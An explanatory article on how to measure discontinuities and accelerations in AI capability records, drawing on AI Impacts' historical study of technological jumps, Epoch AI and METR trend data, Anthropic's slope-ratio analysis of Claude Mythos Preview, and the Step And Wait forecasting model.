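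The apparent steady acceleration in the first row disappears when the months end on the 15th. Over the actual gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days, the company gained about 0.6, 2.2 and 2.1 points a month. Its pace seems to have risen once and then stayed about the same, but the scores are too uncertain to be confident even of that. Whether the scores' uncertainty intervals are 90% or 95% makes little difference here, since GPT-5.5 Pro's runs from 158.4 to 170.3 points.

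A full version of this test would start the grid on every possible day and report the range of results. If a slowdown or surge appears on only some of the grids, it comes from the choice of start day.

### When a monthly chart is good enough

Monthly charts work well for what economists call flows, which are quantities that accumulate continuously, such as revenue or the number of requests users send to a model. A flow's total for a month is a meaningful amount. A time horizon is a stock, which has a value at each moment, so adding April's horizon to May's would be meaningless. Hassler makes the same distinction between consumption, which analysts add up over a quarter, and prices or interest rates, for which they have to choose between an average and the last value.

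Monthly totals of flows such as usage or revenue can also mislead. If usage per day stays constant, the monthly total still rises by 11% from a 28-day February to March, so daily averages are safer for comparing months. A product launch in the middle of a month spreads its effect over two monthly changes. If daily revenue follows a random walk, successive changes in the monthly totals are still positively correlated (Working's correlation), so two good months in a row are weaker evidence of momentum than they seem.

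A month-end chart of a capability record is adequate for looking up the record on a particular date, for example to settle a forecast for 31 December. It can also show growth over several years, because shifting any one jump by a few weeks barely changes the total.

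## Measuring a jump against the earlier trend

A doubling of the record is a surprise if the record used to double every five years, but not if it used to double every two months. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, therefore measures a jump by how many years early it came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out three steps:

1. Work out the average rate of progress before the jump.
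2. Divide the jump by that rate, which converts it into years of progress.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous record.

In the group's example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

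The subtraction prevents a long gap between records from being mistaken for a breakthrough. If a record stands for a century and the next one exceeds it by a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, the discontinuity is zero.

To write this as a formula, let x₀ be the first record in the earlier trend, x₁ the last record before the jump, and x₂ the new record. T is the number of years from x₀ to x₁, and t is the number from x₁ to x₂. For a linear trend:

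past rate r = (x₁ − x₀) / T

discontinuity = (x₂ − x₁) / r − t

For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the differences:

past rate g = log(x₁ / x₀) / T

discontinuity = log(x₂ / x₁) / g − t

With base-2 logarithms, 1/g is the doubling time, so the second formula is the jump's size in doublings times the old doubling time, minus the wait. The time horizon had been doubling about every 80 days before o3, which added 1.01 doublings after 51 days, so o3 came about 30 days early. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been 89 days before Claude Opus 4.5, which added 0.58 doublings after 109 days, so Opus 4.5 came about 57 days late.

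How early a jump came depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If the 600 units had been growing by a compounding third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at that level, the jump to 800 would have been 81 years early instead of 95.

AI Impacts lets researchers judge the trend's shape and period, but it follows some conventions. It treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and it usually treats ambiguous ones as exponential. If progress speeds up, a new trend starts at the third point, so it takes two surprising jumps in a row to raise the expected pace.

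### How early was o1-preview?

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, is a good test case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set an ECI record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.9 on 12 September, 0.23 years later. The linear formula applies because ratios of ECI scores are meaningless.

The obvious way to estimate the past rate is to measure from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though other choices are just as easy to defend. The score rose 4.2 points in those 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the 5.85-point jump to o1-preview would have taken 1.78 years, and o1-preview came 1.55 years ahead of the trend.

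| Source of the past rate | Points a year | How early o1-preview came |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.55 years |
| Line through non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 0.7 years |
| Trend before April 2024, including models older than GPT-4 | about 8 | 0.5 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 0.3 years |

The third rate comes from an analysis in which Epoch AI found that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. This implies a rate of about 8 points a year before then.

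The first and third rates differ mainly because of GPT-4, which was far ahead of earlier models and was followed by a year in which the record barely rose. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes that flat year but leaves out the earlier rise, while the third rate includes both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet widens the gap between the rates. In the September 2026 data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 lies about 3.2 points above the fitted line for non-reasoning models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies about 1.1 points below it, so a rate calculated from those two models alone is lower than the slope of the fitted line.

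Half a year seems the fairer figure because it depends less on a single unusual model. The jump is the same size in every row of the table, but its equivalent in years of progress is that size divided by the past rate, so a slow stretch before a jump makes it look larger.

Measurement error makes it even harder to say how early a jump came. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1 points. The past rate is 7.3 points a year if GPT-4 scored at the bottom of that range, but if it scored at the top, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and any later gain would count as infinitely many years early. Even with the past rate fixed at 3.3 points a year, o1-preview's own interval of 132.2 to 139.3 puts it anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 years early.

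Strictly speaking, the record belonged to o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview. Epoch AI scores it slightly higher, at 136.6. With that score, the jump would be about 1.8 years early at the slowest past rate and 0.6 years early at 8 points a year.

### Looking for jumps in history

AI Impacts developed the measure to find out how often technologies make large jumps, as a starting point for thinking about AI. It collected around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, using questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. It then looked for usable historical data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths.

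In those trends, the group found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. The 88 came from 63 events, since one invention can cause discontinuities on more than one measure. Most of the events occurred in trends so noisy or sparse that a departure from the best guess was not very surprising. The group called a discontinuity "robust" only if it judged it to be a clear break from an established trend. Ten events caused robust discontinuities of over a century.

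| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
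| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, even though the average trend had only about one per thousand years.

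Some of these jumps happen because a technology improves for years before it can do the task being measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that early aeroplanes were no faster than ships and couldn't fly far. If the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes got faster for another 16 years before one could cross non-stop, so all that progress entered the transatlantic speed record at once. AI scores can jump in the same way when a model becomes reliable enough to complete an all-or-nothing task.

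Neither of the study's two AI trends had a ten-year discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. This is weak evidence, because that trend consisted of just two years of contest results. The chess record is much longer, and the rating of the best program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace singles out a point in 2008 for being four years ahead. Another page from the same group, AI Impacts, dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years.

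### The ships that were on trend

The *Great Eastern* was a passenger steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had been about as big as the largest ships overall. The navy's series contained many jumps equal to over ten years of progress on the earlier trend when the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth.

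But the warships fit a hyperbola better. A hyperbolic trend has the form:

size = A / (t* − t)

Here t is the date and A is a constant. Size grows faster and faster and becomes infinite at t*, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the warships had no discontinuities of over ten years, and the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity shrank from 400 years to 11 or 13.

The hyperbola was not necessarily the right trend, because a curve can make every past jump look normal and still be useless for forecasting. A forecaster who trusted this one would have expected ships of unlimited size within about a decade, but on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

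A different choice of trend can also create discontinuities. Land speed records showed no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress against a single linear trend. When the researchers split the records into several linear trends, they found four discontinuities, each of between 12 and 25 years' progress.

### How far to trust the numbers

AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 32% of the 38 trends it studied. It acknowledges that this share is bound to be too high because the researchers went looking for jumps, and it offers its results only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

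In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tries to remove this bias by starting from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called the discontinuities in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big". Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust discontinuities, he estimated a rate of 4 in 50, which he rounds to about 10%. Although his sample is better, his measurements are worse because he relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgment.

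Old data cause a different problem, because gradual progress looks like a leap if historians have lost the intermediate steps. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know about the gins in between. The "robust" label is partly meant to filter out such cases, and Grace would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events. The filter may also remove real jumps. Sempere objects that it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of printing, for which the earlier price trend is unclear.

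Whether there was a jump can depend on the measure used. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly any cheaper for the same explosive power. The 16 trends that tracked a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. By analogy, one would expect more jumps on a single AI benchmark than on an index such as the ECI.

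One commenter on Sempere's article called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging risk, because nearly anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people it affected, as the arrival of large foreign ships was for Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he hadn't searched for variables that would make progress look smooth, and that some of his cases were sudden in the commenter's sense anyway. Radar, for example, went through many gradual improvements during the Second World War but still upset German plans by making submarines much less effective.

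Sudden increases in spending also explain some jumps. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Another commenter on the same article argued that such jumps differ from technological ones because modeling investment in AI can show that a sudden leap in spending is unlikely. A critic replied that a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra mostly assumed there would be no such leap, and didn't remember her examining whether any major actor might be running a secret Manhattan Project. The commenter answered that even a secret trillion-dollar project, when AI projects cost about $100 million, would put computing power slightly less than four years ahead of its trend. A jump in spending still produces a jump in capability, but a forecaster who tracks budgets may be able to anticipate it.

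### A base rate for AI

The two investigations give several possible base rates for a large robust discontinuity, meaning one of at least a century.

| Base rate | AI Impacts | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies or trends that ever have one | 32% | About 10% |
| Chance per year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of new data points that are one | 1.4% | – |
| Share of total progress | 14% | – |

The agreement on 0.1% a year is partly a coincidence. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged the rates. Pooling the years from all the trends instead gives about 0.02%, because a few trends span thousands of years with little data. Sempere multiplied his 10% by a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that do have a large discontinuity. For AI, he raised the two figures to 30% and 2%, which gives 0.6% a year, and admitted that he had no principled way of choosing them.

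Grace came to think that large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". Sempere, with a different emphasis, concludes that they are "not uncommon". Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to accompany changes in the pace of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which seems to predate the full tally, finds no convincing reason to think a large jump in AI is more likely than the low base rate suggests, but leaves the question open.

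These rates are little help in forecasting the next AI record, because the thresholds are in calendar years of earlier progress, and AI improves so fast that even ten years of progress is an enormous jump. At 8 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity on the ECI would require a jump of more than 80 points. The record rose by only 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The time horizon doubles every 113 days, so a one-hour record would have to jump to about 600,000 years. AI could transform the economy without ever producing even what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity.

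The historical study didn't count jumps that came weeks or months early, which are the ones that matter to an AI forecaster. Recent AI records are a better guide. In Epoch AI's September data, the ECI record rose 12 times between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, at a fitted rate of 14 points a year. By the linear formula at that rate, seven of the jumps came early and five came late. The jump furthest ahead of the trend was o1, which came about two months early in December 2024. A forecaster at the time would have seen larger surprises, because the rate used here was fitted to these same records.

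## Telling a single jump from a lasting acceleration

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Either the trend had shifted up once and would continue at its old slope, or progress had permanently sped up. The first high score fits both explanations equally well, but forecasts for a year later can differ by more than 30 points depending on which one is assumed.

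### Three patterns in one equation

Suppose the scores of record-setting models follow a straight line until a date τ, the breakpoint, when something changes:

before τ: score = a + bt

after τ: score = a + bt + J + c(t − τ)

Here b is the old slope, J is a one-off gain on top of the old trend, and c is the extra slope that starts at the breakpoint.

| Pattern | J | c |
|---|---|---|
| A jump, after which the old slope resumes | Above 0 | 0 |
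| A new slope without a jump | 0 | Above 0 |
| A jump and a new slope | Above 0 | Above 0 |

The slope ratio is the new slope divided by the old one, or (b + c) / b. If there is a jump but no change in slope, the true ratio is 1.

The first record after the breakpoint, at time t₁, gives only one new piece of information, which is its distance above the old trend:

distance = J + c(t₁ − τ)

One measurement can't determine both J and c, and τ is usually unknown too. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the old trend at 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Both figures are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI includes internal benchmarks and isn't comparable with the public index. All four explanations below match Mythos Preview's score exactly.

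| Explanation | J | Slope after the break | Distance above the old trend six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump only | 5.8 | 13.6 | 5.8 |
| A new slope since Opus 4.5 | 0 | 29.4 | 13.7 |
| Half jump, half new slope since Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 31.0 | 14.5 |
| A new slope since Opus 4.6 | 0 | 48.3 | 23.2 |

The two middle rows are still less than a point apart after six months. Opus 4.6's own score can't reliably separate them either. A new slope since Opus 4.5 should have put Opus 4.6 about three points above the old trend, but that is within the usual error of such a score, and Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to fit the old trend.

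### How many later records it takes

Later records help because a jump leaves a constant gap above the old trend, while a new slope makes the gap grow. If n records arrive after the break, Δ years apart, and each score has an independent error of σ points, then:

standard error of the new slope = σ / (Δ × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

When a series already has many records, doubling their number cuts the error almost threefold, mainly because the series then covers twice as much time. Three records in the same week would barely reduce the error.

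The next table shows how many records are needed after the first surprising one for an 80% chance of detecting the extra slope, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The calculation uses an old slope of 13.6 points a year and a record every two months.

| True slope ratio | Error of 1 point | Error of 2 points | Error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

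With an error of two points, confirming a doubled pace takes four more records, or eight months. These figures are minimums because the calculation assumes that the old slope and the date of the break are known.

Ho and colleagues detected accelerations faster in simulations. They generated artificial benchmark scores for models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed, estimated capabilities from the scores, and fitted a line with one breakpoint, placed at whatever date fit best. An acceleration counted as detected once the ratio between the two slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

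The same method also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling of speed and the method always caught it, only about 23% of alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation, alongside other evidence.

On real data, their method put the breakpoint in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year on their original scale. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. The date is odd because the first reasoning models came out five months later. This may be because the two pieces of the fitted line have to meet, so the line can't jump and must bend early to get close to the higher points after a jump. A fitted breakpoint may therefore come well before the event that caused it.

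### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the Mythos Preview card partly to look for this kind of acceleration. It combined scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks were internal. Anthropic then took each Claude model's best configuration, dropped every model that didn't beat its predecessors, and fitted two straight lines to the rest, one on each side of a breakpoint. It repeated the fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

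The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the Forecasting AI Futures blog, gives the slopes used to calculate the lowest and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 | 134 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 | 61 days |

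Anthropic describes the error bars on Mythos Preview's AECI score as "quite large". One reason is that most benchmarks were too easy for the model, which left few that could pin down its score. Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap heavily, so they differ from one another less than independent sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, this method would give an interval only about half as wide as a standard 95% interval. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its intervals may be too narrow for the same reason.

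Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. But it concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. It is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

The walk-forward check tests whether every new model looks like a break when it comes out. For each past release date, Anthropic refitted the entire index using only the data available then. If Opus 4.5 and its predecessors had also seemed to bend the trend at the time, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. The card doesn't include a result for each model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, but said it didn't know whether later models would continue the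 new trend.

### Why a late breakpoint gives a steep slope

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the second line is fitted to two models released 61 days apart. An error of one point in either score changes the slope by six points a year. If the scores had independent standard errors of two points, the 95% interval for the slope would be about ±33 points a year. Both models were scored on many of the same tests, so they probably share some errors, which would narrow the interval.

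The release date matters just as much. The blog article estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. A gain of eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been 32 points a year.

A slope ratio also has no separate place for a jump, so it turns any gain after the breakpoint into slope. If the truth is a jump of J and an unchanged slope b, and the last record comes T years after the breakpoint, then:

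apparent slope ratio ≈ 1 + J / (bT)

For Mythos Preview's 5.8 points, this gives an apparent slope ratio of 3.6 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 and 2.2 with it at Opus 4.5. A jump with no change in slope could therefore have produced ratios much like Anthropic's. After a full year, the apparent ratio would have fallen to 1.4, whereas a real change in slope would have kept it high. Reports of a slope ratio should show it for several breakpoints and update it as new records arrive.

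The rate of 48 points a year is well below the 67.4 from Anthropic's fit. At 67.4, the model would have gained 11 points in 61 days, or eight points in only 43. The article suggests that the chart may have been misread. Anthropic may also have used different dates from the public ones, since its staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February. Or the second line may start from the fitted trend instead of Opus 4.6's own score.

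The later figure of 5.8 points above trend is consistent with the smaller gain. The old trend would have added 2.3 points in 61 days, so Mythos Preview would be 8.1 points above the trend's level at Opus 4.6's release. But Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, and by then its estimate of the old slope had fallen from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

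### What the next models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's 5.8 points equal about five months of progress at the old rate. If Anthropic had started to improve all its models faster, one might have expected a higher score from Opus 4.7, but nine days left little time for Mythos Preview to help develop it.

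Opus 4.8 followed the same pattern. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 evaluations, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Changing the benchmarks lowered Mythos Preview's score by almost three points from the 161 on the original chart, but barely affected its lead over Opus 4.7.

Neither Opus model affected the official slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that advance its frontier. The ratio is therefore slow to correct after a large jump, since several weaker models can follow the old trend without changing the ratio.

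Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and Opus 5 on 24 July. Anthropic scored them at 161.3 and 162.1, too close to tell apart. The next table compares these scores with predictions made by extending each slope from Mythos Preview. The lower prediction in each range starts from 158.3 and the higher one from 161.

| | Mythos 5, after 63 days | Opus 5, after 108 days |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope, 15.7 points a year | 161.0 to 163.7 | 162.9 to 165.6 |
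| Breakpoint at Opus 4.5, 28.8 points a year | 163.3 to 166.0 | 166.8 to 169.5 |
| Breakpoint at Opus 4.6, 67.4 points a year | 169.9 to 172.6 | 178.2 to 180.9 |
| Measured score and 95% interval | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) |

The slope of 67.4 clearly failed, since it was about 16 points too high by July. The old slope fits best, which suggests a jump followed by ordinary progress. The slope of 28.8 fits less well but remains possible, especially if the intervals are too narrow. Even the old trend with no jump, continued from Opus 4.6's 153, would have reached about 158 in June and 160 in July, inside both intervals. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different versions of the index.

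Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of its system card, notes that Anthropic pitched it as faster than Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, at half the price. So whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had reached a cheaper class of model within four months. Anthropic didn't interpret this as a further change in slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

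By November the case for a lasting acceleration was stronger. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times and METR estimated 1.9, but a single jump of 5.8 points, spread over a year, would raise the average slope only about 1.4 times. If those estimates were right, either more jumps had followed or the slope had risen too. However, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times included the 1.4 expected from one jump with no change in slope.

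### The 87-hour forecast

Soon after the release, the author of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the AECI jump into a time horizon. At 4.28 times the old pace, two months bring about 8.6 months of progress. The horizon had been doubling roughly every three months, so that makes 2.86 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours:

12 × 2^2.86 = 87 hours

METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecast is above the whole interval, and much of the excess comes from the late breakpoint. The eight points read off the chart equal 6.1 months at the old slope, or about two doublings, which would give 49 hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the public index, one doubling for every five points, would give 36 hours. Both figures are within METR's interval.

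But METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its result is weak evidence against a much longer horizon. The 12-hour starting point was also very uncertain.

The author found support for a time horizon above 40 hours in Anthropic's card, which reports that Mythos Preview passed the level equivalent to 40 hours of human work on two of three research tasks. One of those two results is the model's best speed-up of a program for AI chips, which shows what the model can sometimes do, but the time horizon requires success half the time.

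The article also shows how much a forecast depends on the growth rate after a jump. If the horizon doubled every month from 87 hours, it would reach about 11,100 hours in seven months. With the old three-month doubling time, it would reach about 440 hours. The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier and didn't consider monthly doubling likely.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

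In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for an industry-wide acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight curves to each measure:

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
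- a line with at most one breakpoint
- a line whose slope grows logarithmically
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date

A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. It used an expanding-window test, fitting each curve to the data up to an early date, measuring the curve's error on all later data, then adding one observation and repeating the process. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six months, which prevented it from picking whichever horizon favoured an acceleration.

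Epoch AI then tested the ranking by removing observations from each of its four versions of the data and checking whether a different curve ranked first.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, which is the third pattern in the equation. The earlier ECI figures are consistent with this, since a line through the non-reasoning records rises by about 6 points a year, while later records have risen by about 14 points a year.

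Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it is now. The two-line model also requires someone to decide which models count as reasoning models, and forecasters in 2024 didn't yet know that this was the distinction that mattered. Epoch AI acknowledges that the boundary is blurred, because developers also increased reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the computing power models use to answer, all within a few months.

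WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them much for such conditions. But the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

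### Could the curve be levelling off?

None of the five smooth curves in Epoch AI's list can slow down, because Epoch AI constrained them to be straight or to bend upwards. Sceptics can reasonably ask for a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. For a time horizon h in minutes, the usual version is:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and k sets the initial growth rate. At the inflection point t₀, the horizon measured in minutes stops accelerating and equals L/2. The horizon at that point therefore determines the ceiling, because it can at most double afterward.

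Interpolating between o3 and GPT-5 on a logarithmic scale gives a horizon of about 164 minutes in mid-June 2025. A sigmoid fit with its inflection at that point would have a ceiling of twice that, 328 minutes or about 5.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November. The jumps in the example series had also been shrinking, so a sigmoid of this kind would have looked reasonable at the end of 2025.

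The 5.5-hour ceiling failed within three months. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was more than twice the ceiling, though the lower end of its interval was 5 hours, just below the ceiling. For Mythos Preview, even the lower end of METR's interval was 8.5 hours. METR's tasks are too short to measure the strongest models precisely, but they are long enough to rule out a ceiling of 5.5 hours.

A sigmoid in the logarithm of the horizon is much harder to reject. On such a curve, the horizon doubles fastest at the inflection point, and the record did grow faster before June 2025 than in the months after it. It doubled about every 73 days from GPT-4o to o3, and about every 115 days from o3 to Opus 4.6. But the curve is symmetric, so at least as many doublings follow the inflection point as had been recorded before it. The horizon had by then risen from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to 164 minutes, a factor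 of 328. Another factor of 328 would take it to about 900 hours, or 22 working weeks. Even if the inflection has passed, expecting little further progress could be badly wrong.

The public ECI shows no sign of a peak around that date. The record score rose about 13 points in the 11 months before GPT-5 and about 12 in the 10 months after it, or between 14 and 15 points a year in both periods.

These tests don't rule out a later ceiling. A sceptic can refit the sigmoid after each record and move its inflection point later, but a curve that needs refitting after every surprise doesn't help predict the next one. The early part of a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential, so forecasters can't locate the ceiling from past data until growth has slowed.

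A gradual jump is even harder to tell from a lasting acceleration. If a new training method takes two years to spread and mature, J arrives in small pieces, and the slope appears to have risen for those two years. Epoch AI's faster trend for reasoning models could be a gradual jump of this kind.

### A bend does not reveal its cause

Even a perfectly measured change in slope wouldn't show what caused it, because more staff or computing power could produce the same change. This matters to Anthropic because one question in its safety policy is whether AI itself has dramatically accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress.

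Anthropic concluded that the bend at Mythos Preview didn't reflect a doubling due to AI. Its main evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that earlier models had given them no significant help. Anthropic says this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information.

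The order of events supports part of that conclusion. Mythos Preview couldn't have accelerated the work that produced it, so any help must have come from weaker models, and its own contribution could appear only in its successors. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but they turned out to be smaller than people had thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. (Anthropic's productivity survey, by its own estimate, implied less than a doubling too.)

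An increase in computing power may also explain the jump. The blog article quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with around 10^27 operations and that larger or better pretraining, the first and biggest stage of training, explained much of the gain. That amount is roughly on the long-run industry trend, but it could still have been unusually large for Anthropic. A one-off increase in computing power would produce a jump and then a return to the old slope, whereas AI that helps to build better AI could keep raising the slope. Forecasters who agree on all the scores so far can therefore make very different predictions for the next year.

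The acceleration in 2024 has other possible explanations too. Becker doubts that reinforcement learning explains most of the bend in METR's trend. He suspects that METR's tasks have become more like the tasks developers train on, since both must be easy to check automatically. Progress on those tasks would be real, but it would represent a shrinking share of all work. He adds that some of METR's harder tasks may suit AI unusually well, for instance because a model can check its score any number of times. WeirdML's straight line is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

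Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out a large speedup from AI, reasoning that such a speedup would make overall progress accelerate. This is usually sensible, but a simultaneous slowdown could hide the speedup. If AI made research 1.3 times as fast while scarcer computing power or harder problems slowed it by the same factor, the trend would stay straight.

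## Forecasting the next jump

An average rate gives a rough idea of where the record will be in a year, but not when it will next move or by how much. Sood and colleagues' Step And Wait (SAW) model predicts both. In this model, a technology's performance stays flat for a random wait, rises by a random step, and then stays flat again.

Steps and waits each follow a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities. Its shape parameter controls how regular they are. With a shape of 1, a wait has the same chance of ending each day, however long it has lasted. Higher shapes make waits more similar in length.

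Every technology has its own typical step and typical wait. SAW estimates them partly from that technology's history and partly from other technologies. Without explanatory variables, the forecast for the next step is:

expected next step = M × (1/b + sum of past steps) / (Mn + a − 1)

M is the shape of the step distribution, n is the number of steps so far, and a and b describe how typical steps vary between technologies. The formula is easier to understand as a weighted average:

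expected next step = w × this technology's average step + (1 − w) × the average across technologies

w = Mn / (Mn + a − 1)

If M is 2 and a is 5, a technology's own history gets 60% of the weight after three steps and 83% after ten. A new technology has no history, so its forecast comes entirely from other technologies. The formula for the wait has the same form but its own parameters.

SAW can also adjust for explanatory variables, such as the year a technology was introduced, the number of competing technologies and the length of the wait before a step. Each variable multiplies the expected step or wait by some factor. Sood and colleagues show that the likelihood separates into a step part and a wait part, so each can be fitted on its own.

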